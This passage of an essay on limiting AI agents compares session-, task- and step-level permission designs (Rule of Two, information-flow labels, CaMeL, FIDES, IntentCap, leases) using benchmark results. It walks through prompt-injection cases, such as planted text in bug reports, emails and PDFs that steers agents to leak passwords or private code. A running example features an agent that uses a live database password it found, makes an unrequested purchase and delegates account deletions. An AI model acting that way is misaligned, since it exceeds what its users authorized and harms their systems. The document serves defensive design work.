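Suppose the operator had turned the developer's first request into a grant that lets the agent read and edit the project's code, run tests, change table structures in the staging database, and hand work to one layer of subagents. A child grant for "tidy up test accounts" would fail at step 9, because the parent grant doesn't allow deleting accounts. Renaming the purpose "fix-test/tidy-accounts" would get it past the spelling check, but the parent grant still wouldn't allow the deletion.

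The result would change if the operator granted slightly wider permissions. The checkout test places trial orders, so the operator might reasonably let the agent delete records from staging. The subagent could then hold that permission too, and step 9 would satisfy every condition even though nobody asked for the work. Claude Code's check at handoff would have a better chance of catching the step, since the developer mentioned only a test and a comparison of monitoring services in their messages.

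Even with this wider grant, DelegateGuard would stop the subagent at step 10 if the customer accounts were in the live database, because the grant covers only staging. The subagent could therefore misread the brief without harming a customer. If it inherited its parent's permissions instead, no similar check would stop it. It would start without the conversation in which the parent found the live password, but the password would still be in the configuration file, and a subagent that could not log in might look for it as its parent did.

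If the developer did want the old accounts removed, someone responsible for accounts could give the subagent a new grant. The grant would have to specify which database to use, how to recognize a test account, and whether "tidy up" means deleting accounts or only disabling them. The parent's four-word instruction specified none of this. The check on return would detect the deletions only after they had happened, and it would warn the parent, which would still have to tell the developer.

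## Limits attached to the session

An operator who wants to keep an agent within its authority can attach limits to the session. A fixed limit, such as a sandbox, is set before the run starts and determines which tools, files and network connections the agent can use throughout. A history-dependent limit changes with what the agent has already done in the session. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email might lose the ability to send money until the session ends. Both kinds have precedents in rules for people who share a computer system.

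### Roles that exclude each other

Many companies attach permissions to roles, such as programmer or database administrator, and assign people to those roles. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), an American standard for such systems, defines a session as a link between a user and the user's active roles. Someone who holds both roles can open a session as a programmer only, so a mistyped command can't change the live database. If the active roles stay the same until the session closes, they set a fixed limit.

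The standard also covers dynamic separation of duty, a rule that certain roles cannot be active together in one session, even if one person holds them all. Suppose a company lets Ana both request and approve purchases, but lists the two roles as exclusive. She opens a session as a requester and asks for a $9,000 server. When she tries to activate the approver role, the system blocks her because the requester role is active. She can still approve a colleague's purchase by opening a separate session as an approver. But if the system checks only which roles are active, she can approve her own request the same way.

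### The Chinese Wall

A record of past access would close that loophole. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) presents a model that uses such a record to limit which files financial analysts with competing clients may open. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened that company's dataset or have opened nothing in its conflict class.

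In the paper's example, the system holds files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company-A's files, the analyst may still open Bank-A's, because a bank doesn't compete with an oil company, but can no longer open Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company-B's files first, the system would block Oil Company-A's instead.

A second rule restricts writing, because the analyst could otherwise copy Oil Company-A's figures into Bank-A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company-B could read them. Information that no longer identifies a company is exempt from both rules.

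Brewer and Nash attach the wall to the person rather than the program, because an analyst could otherwise use two programs to read both oil companies' files. After logging out, people also still remember what they read. If nothing carries over between sessions, a model in a new session doesn't remember what it read in the last one, so attaching such a limit to the session makes more sense for agents than for people.

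### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, applies to agents that might encounter prompt injection. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to gather the user's private messages and send them to an attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The operator can prevent it by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by running it without real private data, or by having a person check each message before it goes to a new recipient. If a job requires all three properties, the agent must start a new session partway through or work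 under supervision.

An operator can use the rule as a fixed limit by choosing the two properties in advance. Meta also allows some changes during a session. For example, an agent could do research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Its earlier actions restrict its later ones, as with the Chinese Wall.

Fowler's egg purchase had all three properties, because the agent read shops' pages, had access to his saved cards and could place orders, so the rule would have required his confirmation. The rule would not have required confirmation for the PocketOS deletion if the agent had read nothing from outside the company, and Crane mentions no outside text in the sequence of events. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

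### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control ties the limit to what the agent has read. The harness labels each piece of data with how trustworthy it is and who may see it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

In the simplest version, the whole session has one label. If its history contains the messages m₁ to mₙ, then

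L(history) = L(m₁) ⊔ L(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(mₙ)

where ⊔ means taking the stricter label for both trust and secrecy. Another message can make the session's label stricter but never looser.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. One report contains a planted instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. Reading the report makes the session untrusted. The agent may still open the password file, but doing so also makes the session private. The harness then blocks the public comment, even if the planted instruction has fooled the model. The harness would also stop the agent from changing any of the project's files, because the session contains untrusted text.

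CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, labels individual values instead of the whole session. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The main model receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has a second model extract the address, and sends the reminder. The second model reads the email but has no tools.

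Planted text in the email can't add a step to the program, but it could supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the tags before each tool call. If the address comes from an untrusted source, the system can refuse to send the reminder or ask the user.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the main model continue planning as results arrive. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the model needs information from a variable, a second model without tools can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A one-word answer leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, so a policy may allow further actions after it.

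*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that serve one user over many queries. The main model writes a complete plan for each query, and the system checks the labels throughout the plan before running any of it. The system then saves the results with their labels. For later queries, the main model sees only a description of each saved result, and the system retrieves the contents and their saved label when it runs the plan.

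### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Its attacks are instructions planted in the data that the agent reads.

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL with three models. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. With Qwen3.6-35B, completion fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. With Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by only about three points, but from just 29.8%. In another rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in Hempel and colleagues' tests, so CaMeL might complete more tasks in ordinary use, but with more approval prompts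 for the user.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that applies the strictest label to the whole session. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no limits | Basic agent, limits enforced | FIDES, limits enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
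| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without limits, 152 attacks on the basic agent succeeded. With limits enforced, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables, recovered some of the tasks lost to the limits. It completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the restricted basic agent on average, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. In travel, however, hiding the text reduced task completion, because the policy already allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o struggled with the variables.

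Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano in August 2026. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when SPA checked the labels, but it completed only 29.0% of tasks, compared with 53.0% without the check. In a version of the benchmark that spread each task over several queries, the check lowered completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The recorded attack rate in that version was 0.2%, which included two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

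The labels added little measured security in these tests. Writing the plan before reading any results had already limited successful attacks to four in 949 single-query runs. Checking the labels stopped those four but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The comparison probably understates the labels' value, because the attack was mostly designed to change the agent's plan, which SPA had already fixed. The tests rarely covered whether harmful data saved in one query could affect a later one.

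### The case for session limits

The case for attaching limits to the session is that an operator can enforce them outside the model, they catch harmful combinations of individually harmless actions, and they require little effort from the user.

Enforcement outside the model matters because, as Microsoft points out, anything an agent can do for a user it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded the tool calls that five small models chose after reading planted instructions, then submitted the same calls under different permissions. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action under broad permissions, but none did when permissions were limited to the assigned actions and files. The experiment supports fixed limits in general, but Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for a single task, and most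 operators would have to write them for a longer and less predictable session.

Enforcement is less secure when it depends on labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Microsoft's version of FIDES, the harness treats data from that tool as trusted and public. Systems that check named tools can also miss what an agent-written script does when it runs. Hempel and colleagues address this by running the agent in a virtual machine and checking every file and network operation that leaves it. A sandbox also covers what scripts do.

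The claim about combinations also holds, but only for combinations that someone has described. In the bug-report example, reading a password file and posting a comment are both permitted, but the limit prevents the agent from doing one after the other. The labels record where data came from and who may see it, but not what the user asked for, so an agent that buys a subscription while trying to be helpful may break no rule. Hempel and colleagues' monitor catches some of the agent's own errors because it also holds back actions that use a value no trusted source supplied. It could still accept a live password from a configuration file that the operator had declared trusted.

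A fixed limit requires only one decision from the user, before the session starts. Someone still has to write the rules, and Willison reports that CaMeL's designers counted writing and maintaining security policies among its main burdens. History-dependent limits can also produce approval prompts throughout the session. Microsoft's version of FIDES can request approval for each blocked action, and users may stop reading the prompts.

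### Too wide or too narrow

A fixed limit has to allow for the most demanding task in the session, so it is too permissive for the others. If an agent repairs a database in the morning and compares products in the afternoon, it can still change the database while reading strangers' web pages. Mühlbacher and Praher raised the same objection to role-based sessions, in which people are likely to activate more roles than their current activity needs. Noyan estimated that limits by role removed far less excess permission than limits by task, which suggests that the problem is large.

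An operator could instead choose a narrow set of tools at the start, but then the agent may lack one it needs. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model removes every tool that the task doesn't seem to require. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this defence on banking tasks with the model DeepSeek-chat. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from only 4.3% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%.

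The best response is to start a new session for each new class of work. The repair session can then have access to the database but not the web, while the research session has access to the web but not the database. This works well when the tasks are separate and the user doesn't mind restarting. It can also reduce the confusion that Chang and colleagues found when agents worked on several unfinished tasks in one conversation.

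### Restrictions that accumulate

History-dependent limits have the opposite problem, because they can tighten until the agent can't do useful work. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the report. A single unnecessary action can therefore limit what the agent can do for the rest of the run. In one Slack task, the agent requested a list of channels although the user had already named the one it needed. The list contained untrusted text, which restricted everything the agent did afterwards.

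A careful operator might want to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the failed banking tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. The labels alone don't let the system distinguish a genuine bill from one with a criminal's account number.

Designers have several ways to loosen the restrictions. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main history, but this can use many more tokens. In tests with agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a design based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and one based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Another option is endorsement, in which a programmer specifies checks that let the agent treat an untrusted value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that an agent with endorsement completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which completed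 18 of 48, but endorsement weakened security somewhat.

Hempel and colleagues' system holds back an uncertain action while the agent continues working on a temporary copy. A second model later approves or rejects the action based on what followed. With GPT-4.1, the system completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 42.7% when it refused every uncertain action. Only 2.7% of attacks succeeded. But each approval covers only one action, so the next action that uses the same untrusted value has to wait again. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate if they had to work past one held action, but only 62% if there were two or more, so long sessions would probably suffer most.

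### Where a session begins and ends

Users often put several tasks in one session or continue one task in the next, so limits that reset with each session may not match the work being done. If a task leads an agent to lose permissions, a new session might restore them before that task is finished. Restrictions from a finished task might also still apply to later tasks in the same session.

Starting a new session for each class of work helps with successive tasks but less with compound ones. Brewer and Nash proved that an office needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. By the same reasoning, if no two of debugging, purchasing and account administration may share a session, a job that needs all three takes at least three sessions. Those sessions have to share information, which can carry the original risk.

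An agent may find a fix on a public forum and need to apply it to a database. One session could read the forum and write a note, and another could make the change. If the note reaches the second session without the forum's label, it may carry a planted instruction past the limit. If it keeps the label, the second session faces the same restriction as the first. To avoid both problems, somebody has to check the note, or the first session has to send something too limited to hold an instruction, such as a choice from a fixed list of repairs.

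Saved memory has the same effect even when nobody deliberately passes on a note. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. A limit based only on Tuesday's session would have no record of where the number came from. SPA keeps the label with the saved number, so the system can reject the payment. With the label checks on, later queries still retrieved the saved result they needed in 89.9% of cases where one was available.

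A harness that reopens an old session should restore its restrictions as well as its history. Context compaction needs similar care, because a summary of untrusted text may repeat a planted instruction. Microsoft is considering loosening labels after compaction, but this would be safe only if the summary contained nothing harmful.

### The checkout session under two limits

As an example of a fixed limit, suppose the operator gives every debugging session the project's files, a terminal and the staging database, and blocks all other network connections except the one to the model. Steps 1 to 4 go ahead. At step 5, the agent can read the second password because it is in the project's files, but it can't connect to the live database, so the change at step 6 never reaches customers.

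The limit also blocks the comparison the developer requested at step 7, and with it the purchase at step 8. The agent can still hand over the account clean-up to a subagent at step 9. The subagent runs in the same sandbox, so at step 10 it can delete accounts in the staging copy but not in the live database.

The developer can get the comparison by opening a research session that has a browser but no database. The agent could still buy the plan there if the shop's card is saved in the browser. If the operator allows web access in every session to avoid the restart, the agent could also make that purchase during debugging.

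Suppose a history-dependent limit makes the harness block database changes, purchases and account deletions once the session has read text from outside the company. Steps 1 to 6 go ahead, including the change to the live database, because the agent has read only the company's own files. Step 7 is also allowed, but reading the monitoring companies' pages makes the session untrusted, so the harness blocks the purchase at step 8. The handoff at step 9 goes ahead. The harness blocks the deletions at step 10 only if the subagent inherits the session's untrusted label. It should inherit the label, because a model that had read those pages wrote its brief.

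The result depends on the order of the requests. If the developer had asked for the comparison first, the limit would have stopped the migration on the staging copy at step 4, even though the developer had supplied the credential for it. The same would happen if the operator labelled the checkout's error logs as untrusted, which would be reasonable if they include names and addresses that customers typed in. A Chinese Wall between the staging and live databases would handle these steps better, because once the session had opened the staging database at step 4, it could not open the live one at step 6, whichever request came first. But the harness would need information about which database each password opens, which the agent didn't have.

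## Limits attached to the task or step

A limit on a whole session applies to every task in it, so it is usually too wide for some tasks or too narrow for others. An operator can instead attach limits to each task or step. The agent then receives permissions for one task or step, loses them when it ends, and receives new ones for the next.

### Permissions that end with the work

*Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) bases an early version of this idea on signing a form. A sales clerk who signs an order permits certain actions for a limited time and takes responsibility for them. The paper calls the computer equivalent of a signature an authorization-step. Each authorization-step lists the people entitled to grant it, records who granted it, and has its own set of permissions.

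Each permission has a usage count. A bank transfer, for example, needs one withdrawal and one deposit. If each permission has a count of one, the system switches it off after a single use, so a second withdrawal fails. The system can also put an authorization-step on hold, which disables its permissions until someone reinstates it.

Thomas and Sandhu warned that without such a system, permissions come on too early or too late and often stay on long after the task ends. They were still building a prototype and had in mind office procedures whose steps someone writes in advance. A language model chooses its steps as it works, so an operator can't list them all beforehand.

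*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adapts the idea to coding agents with a system called PORTICO. In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. A written task contract allows it to request the second file when the work reaches that step. The agent requests the file and edits it, and once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access and blocks any attempt to reuse the old permission.

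Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both did equally well on the tasks. After the subgoal ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission, and the other system allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design, but the equal task performance suggests that withdrawing permissions need not interfere with the work.

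Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read, such as a password, from the session's history.

### IntentCap and its four sources

A lease is a grant that expires after a set time or number of uses. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system that issues leases for the current task. Each lease has fields, such as the tool, destination and approval, and only one kind of source may fill each field.

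In one example, a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets, and create one issue (a report or request) in a named code repository. The agent uses a skill, a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of job.

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the repository org/proj |
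| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | How to call the tool, and the scope of its credentials | The form of an issue |
| Runtime environment | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

IntentCap handles the issue as follows:

1. A labeller marks each input by where it came from. The user's message counts as the user's request, and text from the PDFs counts as the runtime environment.
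2. A trusted program works out the most that the user has authorized, using the selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals in the message.
3. A language model proposes a lease to create an issue. The repository field copies "org/proj" and points to the place in the user's message where that name appears. The text of the issue may draw on the PDFs. The lease allows one issue and expires on first use.
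4. A checker, which is ordinary code without a language model, confirms that each field came from the right source and that the lease stays within what the user authorized. Only then does the tool create the issue.

Suppose one PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to create the issue in "attacker/repo". The model might propose a lease naming that repository, but it couldn't point to the name in the user's message, so the checker would refuse the lease. The same check catches mistakes, such as the model reading a table heading as the name of the repository. The PDFs can still influence the text of the issue, so that text could include a planted falsehood.

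Leases can only narrow what the user authorized, and a subtask gets less authority than its parent, as in the narrowing rule for subagents. IntentCap enforces leases both when the agent calls a tool and in the operating system, which can block file, program and network operations that a script attempts.

#### Results and gaps

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four agent benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a set based on tau2-bench, the customer-service test, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

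They then tested whether separating the sources mattered. When they merged all four into one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). When they merged sources in pairs, it accepted 43% to 50% in the cases they report. In these events, at least, the protection depended heavily on keeping the user's words separate from everything else.

The evaluation is preliminary. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often complete attacks succeed against a working agent, how much the checks slow it down, or what happens when an attacker targets the labelling. Some inputs are also hard to label. If a user pastes a document into a message, its text could be the user's instruction or someone else's, so the prototype gives that text no authority. This is safe, but it would frustrate a developer who pastes in a colleague's instructions and wants the agent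 to follow them.

Three of the four benchmarks test planted instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that overstep on their own initiative. The design should stop some of these cases too. For example, if an agent decided to buy a monitoring plan, no words in the developer's message would support the purchase.

### Predicting what a task needs

IntentCap derives much of a lease from details the user has selected or named. Noyan's system instead predicted permissions from an ordinary description of the task, and sometimes withheld ones the task needed.

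Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use. The system had to grant every necessary permission in more than 90% of tasks, and on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted had to be necessary. No version met both conditions. In its recommended setting, RoBERTa-large, a small model, averaged 91.5% necessary grants but withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld one in only 11% of tasks in its standard setting, but averaged 84.2% necessary grants.

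A better model might not help much, because the permissions were too coarse. A quarter of the excess grants were for reading databases, where one permission covered both harmless and sensitive data. All 100 test descriptions were of legitimate tasks, so the study doesn't show how the model would respond to a description that an attacker had altered.

Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. The bans added nothing measurable when the prediction model was in place. When Noyan removed the model and applied the bans to everything a role allowed, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments, because the role included both permissions in a pair even though almost none of those tasks needed both.

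### Elastic least privilege

Predicting which permissions an agent will need can fail because its needs change partway through a task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest giving the agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it lease more within an outer boundary set by the owner, called the envelope. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline. A separate ceiling forbids some combinations of permissions regardless of the remaining budget.

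The cost per minute of the extra permissions is:

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of each permission, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The example uses Meta's Rule of Two as the ceiling, and s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any permission that would add the third.

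Suppose an agent that reads public bug reports has to fix a failing build. Because the reports are untrusted, s is 1.5, and read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also lets the agent communicate with outsiders, which raises s to 3. Holding both therefore uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. If it starts with read access, requests write access only after finding the fault, and gives up both when it has finished, it uses 93 units and can write for only six minutes.

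In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect the user's private code. The agent obtains eight repositories, but its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish the eight it has.

These figures come from a short simulation with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They have not tested whether a language model would respond to the prices. An agent that ignored the prices would still run out of budget. But as they point out, a budget limits how long the agent holds a permission, not the harm it does in that time, and an agent can delete a database in seconds.

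### Plan-then-execute designs

Another approach uses the agent's own plan to decide which permissions it needs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) is a guide to this design. A planner writes a complete plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. An executor then carries out the plan and receives only the tools for the current step. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the executor has a calculator during the first step and can't send email until the second.

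As in CaMeL, text the agent reads later can't add a step to the plan, though it can corrupt the data. Fixing the plan in advance was enough to stop nearly all the attacks in Girrens and Wang's experiments.

These limits make an agent less able to adapt. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. They also argue that common tests miss this weakness, because only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan or its permissions. An operator who relied on AgentDojo could therefore choose a design that fails at ordinary debugging.

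### An argument in four premises

The case for attaching limits to the task can be set out like this:

1. The authority an agent needs varies from one task to the next.
2. The harness can identify the current task.
3. The harness can notice a change before the first action of the new task class.
4. Someone entitled to approve the change can do so in time.
5. So by attaching limits to the task, an operator can keep the agent's access close to its authority throughout a session.

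The conclusion includes the words "close to" because an agent can overstep while staying within its task limit. For example, an agent allowed to delete files to tidy a folder can delete the only copy of the passwords.

### Does the necessary authority vary?

This is the best supported of the four premises. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to the code-sharing site GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

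Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, found a similar mismatch in skills. One skill was meant to graph the user's working hours, but its instructions also included sending the report to an outside recipient and collecting details of the user's computer. A user who had requested a synchronized report might accept some of this, but not one who wanted only the graph. Wu and colleagues confirmed at least one action that went beyond a request or was unnecessary for it in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%). They generated the requests themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often users run into such actions.

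The variation matters less if an operator uses an agent for only one kind of work. An agent that only resets passwords needs much the same permissions all day, and a fixed session limit would be simpler.

### Identifying the current task

An agent might describe its own task too broadly. If the harness prompted the agent in the checkout session to describe its task at step 5, "restoring the checkout" would be accurate but would seem to justify almost any action.

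The better designs don't grant permissions based on the agent's description of what it is doing. PORTICO checks the agent's request against a contract, and no wording in the request can create a permission that the contract lacks. IntentCap lets a language model propose a lease, but the destinations and approvals must come from the user. The difficulty then lies in what the user has to specify. Someone has to write PORTICO's contract, and few developers would do so before asking for a bug fix.

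Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and treat the user's request as the grant. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase works out from the request which payment to expect. If Citi reports a balance of $400, signed so that the agent can't forge it, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and sends anything else, even $101, back to the user for approval. In tests, the system accepted all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 calls that differed from the request.

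Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. The assumption is reasonable for payments, where the user knows the recipient and how to calculate the amount. But a developer who asks an agent to "fix the failing checkout test" specifies neither the action nor the object, and couldn't have done so without already knowing the fault.

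Companies would also have to describe tasks in a form that other companies' software can use. Surapani and colleagues report that there is not yet a widely adopted vocabulary for describing the purpose of a task that a person has approved. Without one, a company's database service would be able to make little use of a debugging lease issued by another company.

### Noticing a change in time

Nobody knows the fix when debugging starts, so, as Xiang and colleagues point out, an operator can't say in advance which files a debugging agent will need to read, change or run. A limit that covers only the foreseeable work will block the fix, and widening it to cover every possible fix will make it about as wide as a session limit.

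The harness can refuse whatever the current lease doesn't cover and treat the refusal as a sign that the task may have changed, so it doesn't have to foresee the remedy. A refusal doesn't have to end the work. When Hagverdiyev gave five small models one more turn after a refusal, they took a permitted action or stopped calling tools in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not check whether they finished the task.

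After a refusal, something has to revise the plan. *Kaer* (2026), which does this for groups of agents, starts with a minimal plan and changes it only when a subtask fails. Because the explanation of the failure may come from a malicious agent, it must be chosen from a list that the designers fixed in advance. For example, the list could include "Login refused", which would leave no room for a planted instruction to use another password.

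Other systems look for a change in the agent's behavior. At each step, *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict which tools it might plausibly use next, then compares the prediction with the tool it uses. An unexpected tool doesn't automatically lead to a refusal, since the agent may have good reason to change course. But *ActGuard* predicts only tool names, and in the checkout session the migrations at steps 4 and 6 use the same terminal, so this comparison alone would not flag the second.

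The premise therefore holds when the harness can determine what an action affects, and it is doubtful when one tool can do almost anything. The harness also has to detect when a task ends. A passing test clearly signals that a repair is finished, but a product comparison has no such signal, so the lease would have to end after a set time or at the user's next request.

### Do agents know when to ask?

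When the harness can't detect a change, it relies on the agent to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

Many of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the proposed action was to move a meeting. The user had asked for the move in one version and only for a review of the calendar in the other. When the user hadn't requested the action, the share of trials in which models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The models were stricter than the three students who labelled the scenarios, most of whom would still have acted in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases.

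Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often when doing the tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question, though it could have asked at any time. The tasks also differed from the judgments in other ways, such as not showing the proposed action or mentioning permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, operators can't assume that an agent will stop at a boundary during a task because it recognizes the boundary when someone points to it.

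Written rules helped, and three of the models scored between 97% and 100% when the right decision followed from an explicit policy. An operator would probably do better to write "ask before using any credential I have not given you" than to rely on the agent's sense of what is appropriate. But the test cases were short and clear, and in a long session context compaction may remove the rule.

### Finding someone to approve the change

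The person at the keyboard may not be entitled to approve a new task. Thomas and Sandhu dealt with this by listing who may grant each authorization-step. Coding agents usually have no such list. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points out that older access-control systems separate the right to use a role from the right to assign it. In a coding agent, whoever can answer a permission prompt can also change the policy, because the answer may create a lasting rule.

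The person who can approve a request may be away. The agent could continue with permitted work while it waits, or the system could put the task on hold. An operator who has the system approve the request automatically after a delay has removed the limit.

The form of the question also affects whether the model acts once it has approval. When a model in Pochampally's study stopped to ask, the researcher replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then carried out the action in 97.5% of cases if it had asked a simple permission question, 65% if it had offered an alternative, and 33% if it had asked about timing. "Should I use the other credential, or would you like to send a new one?" is a bad question to ask a hurried developer, because "yes" doesn't answer it.

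### One, five or sixty approvals

Consider an invented run of 60 actions in which the task changes four times. It contains five tasks, each with 12 actions on average. If every unit of work needs its own approval, the counts are:

| Limit attached to | Approvals | Actions covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 60 |
| Task | 5 | 12 on average |
| Action | 60 | 1 |

A single approval for a whole session comes before anyone knows what the later tasks will be. With sixty approval requests, one for each action, the user sees every action but may stop reading, as many of Anthropic's paid testers seemed to do late in a session. Five requests, one for each task, are few enough to read, and each describes a whole piece of work, which people seem to examine more closely than single commands.

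The run needs five requests if everything goes well. Noyan's system of role limits and predictions left 23% of tasks without a necessary permission, which would add about one request over five tasks. If the harness also wrongly detected a change of task at 5% of the 55 points where one action follows another within the same task, it would add nearly three more. The total would then be about nine, still far below sixty. Missing a real change would be worse than a false alarm, because the agent would do a whole task with the wrong permissions.

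Limits on steps would increase the number of requests if each step needed its own approval. With three steps in each task, the user would face 15 requests. Thomas and Sandhu's composite authorizations could prevent this by grouping several steps under one approval while keeping each step's permissions separate.

Combining requests can also make an unusual request easier to notice. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the agent under attack asks for access to another 22 private repositories while it should be summarizing bug reports. The owner sees one request for all 22 and would probably wonder why a summary needs them. Someone who received 22 separate requests might approve the first few without thinking.

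### The checkout session under task limits

Suppose the developer's first request opens a repair lease that lets the agent read and edit the project's code, run tests, and change table structures in the staging database with the credential the developer supplied. The lease covers steps 1 to 4. If the operator had left database changes out of it, the agent would have to ask for permission at step 4, and the developer would probably agree.

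At step 5, the agent can read the configuration file because it is part of the project. It can't use the second credential, because the lease covers only the first. IntentCap would also refuse the connection because the live database's address would come from a file, and only the user's request may supply a destination. The change at step 6 therefore doesn't reach the live database. The agent has to report that the staging login failed, and the developer can send a new password.

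This works only if the harness controls what commands in the terminal can connect to, and not just which tool the agent uses.

The request for a comparison at step 7 opens a research lease with a web browser and no database. The developer doesn't have to start again, as they would under a fixed session limit. If the repair is unfinished, the harness can pause its lease and resume it later. The order of the two requests no longer matters, because reading web pages under one lease doesn't remove permissions from the other. However, the pages remain in the history, so an instruction planted in one of them could still influence the repair. The repair lease would confine any damage to the project's code and the staging copy.

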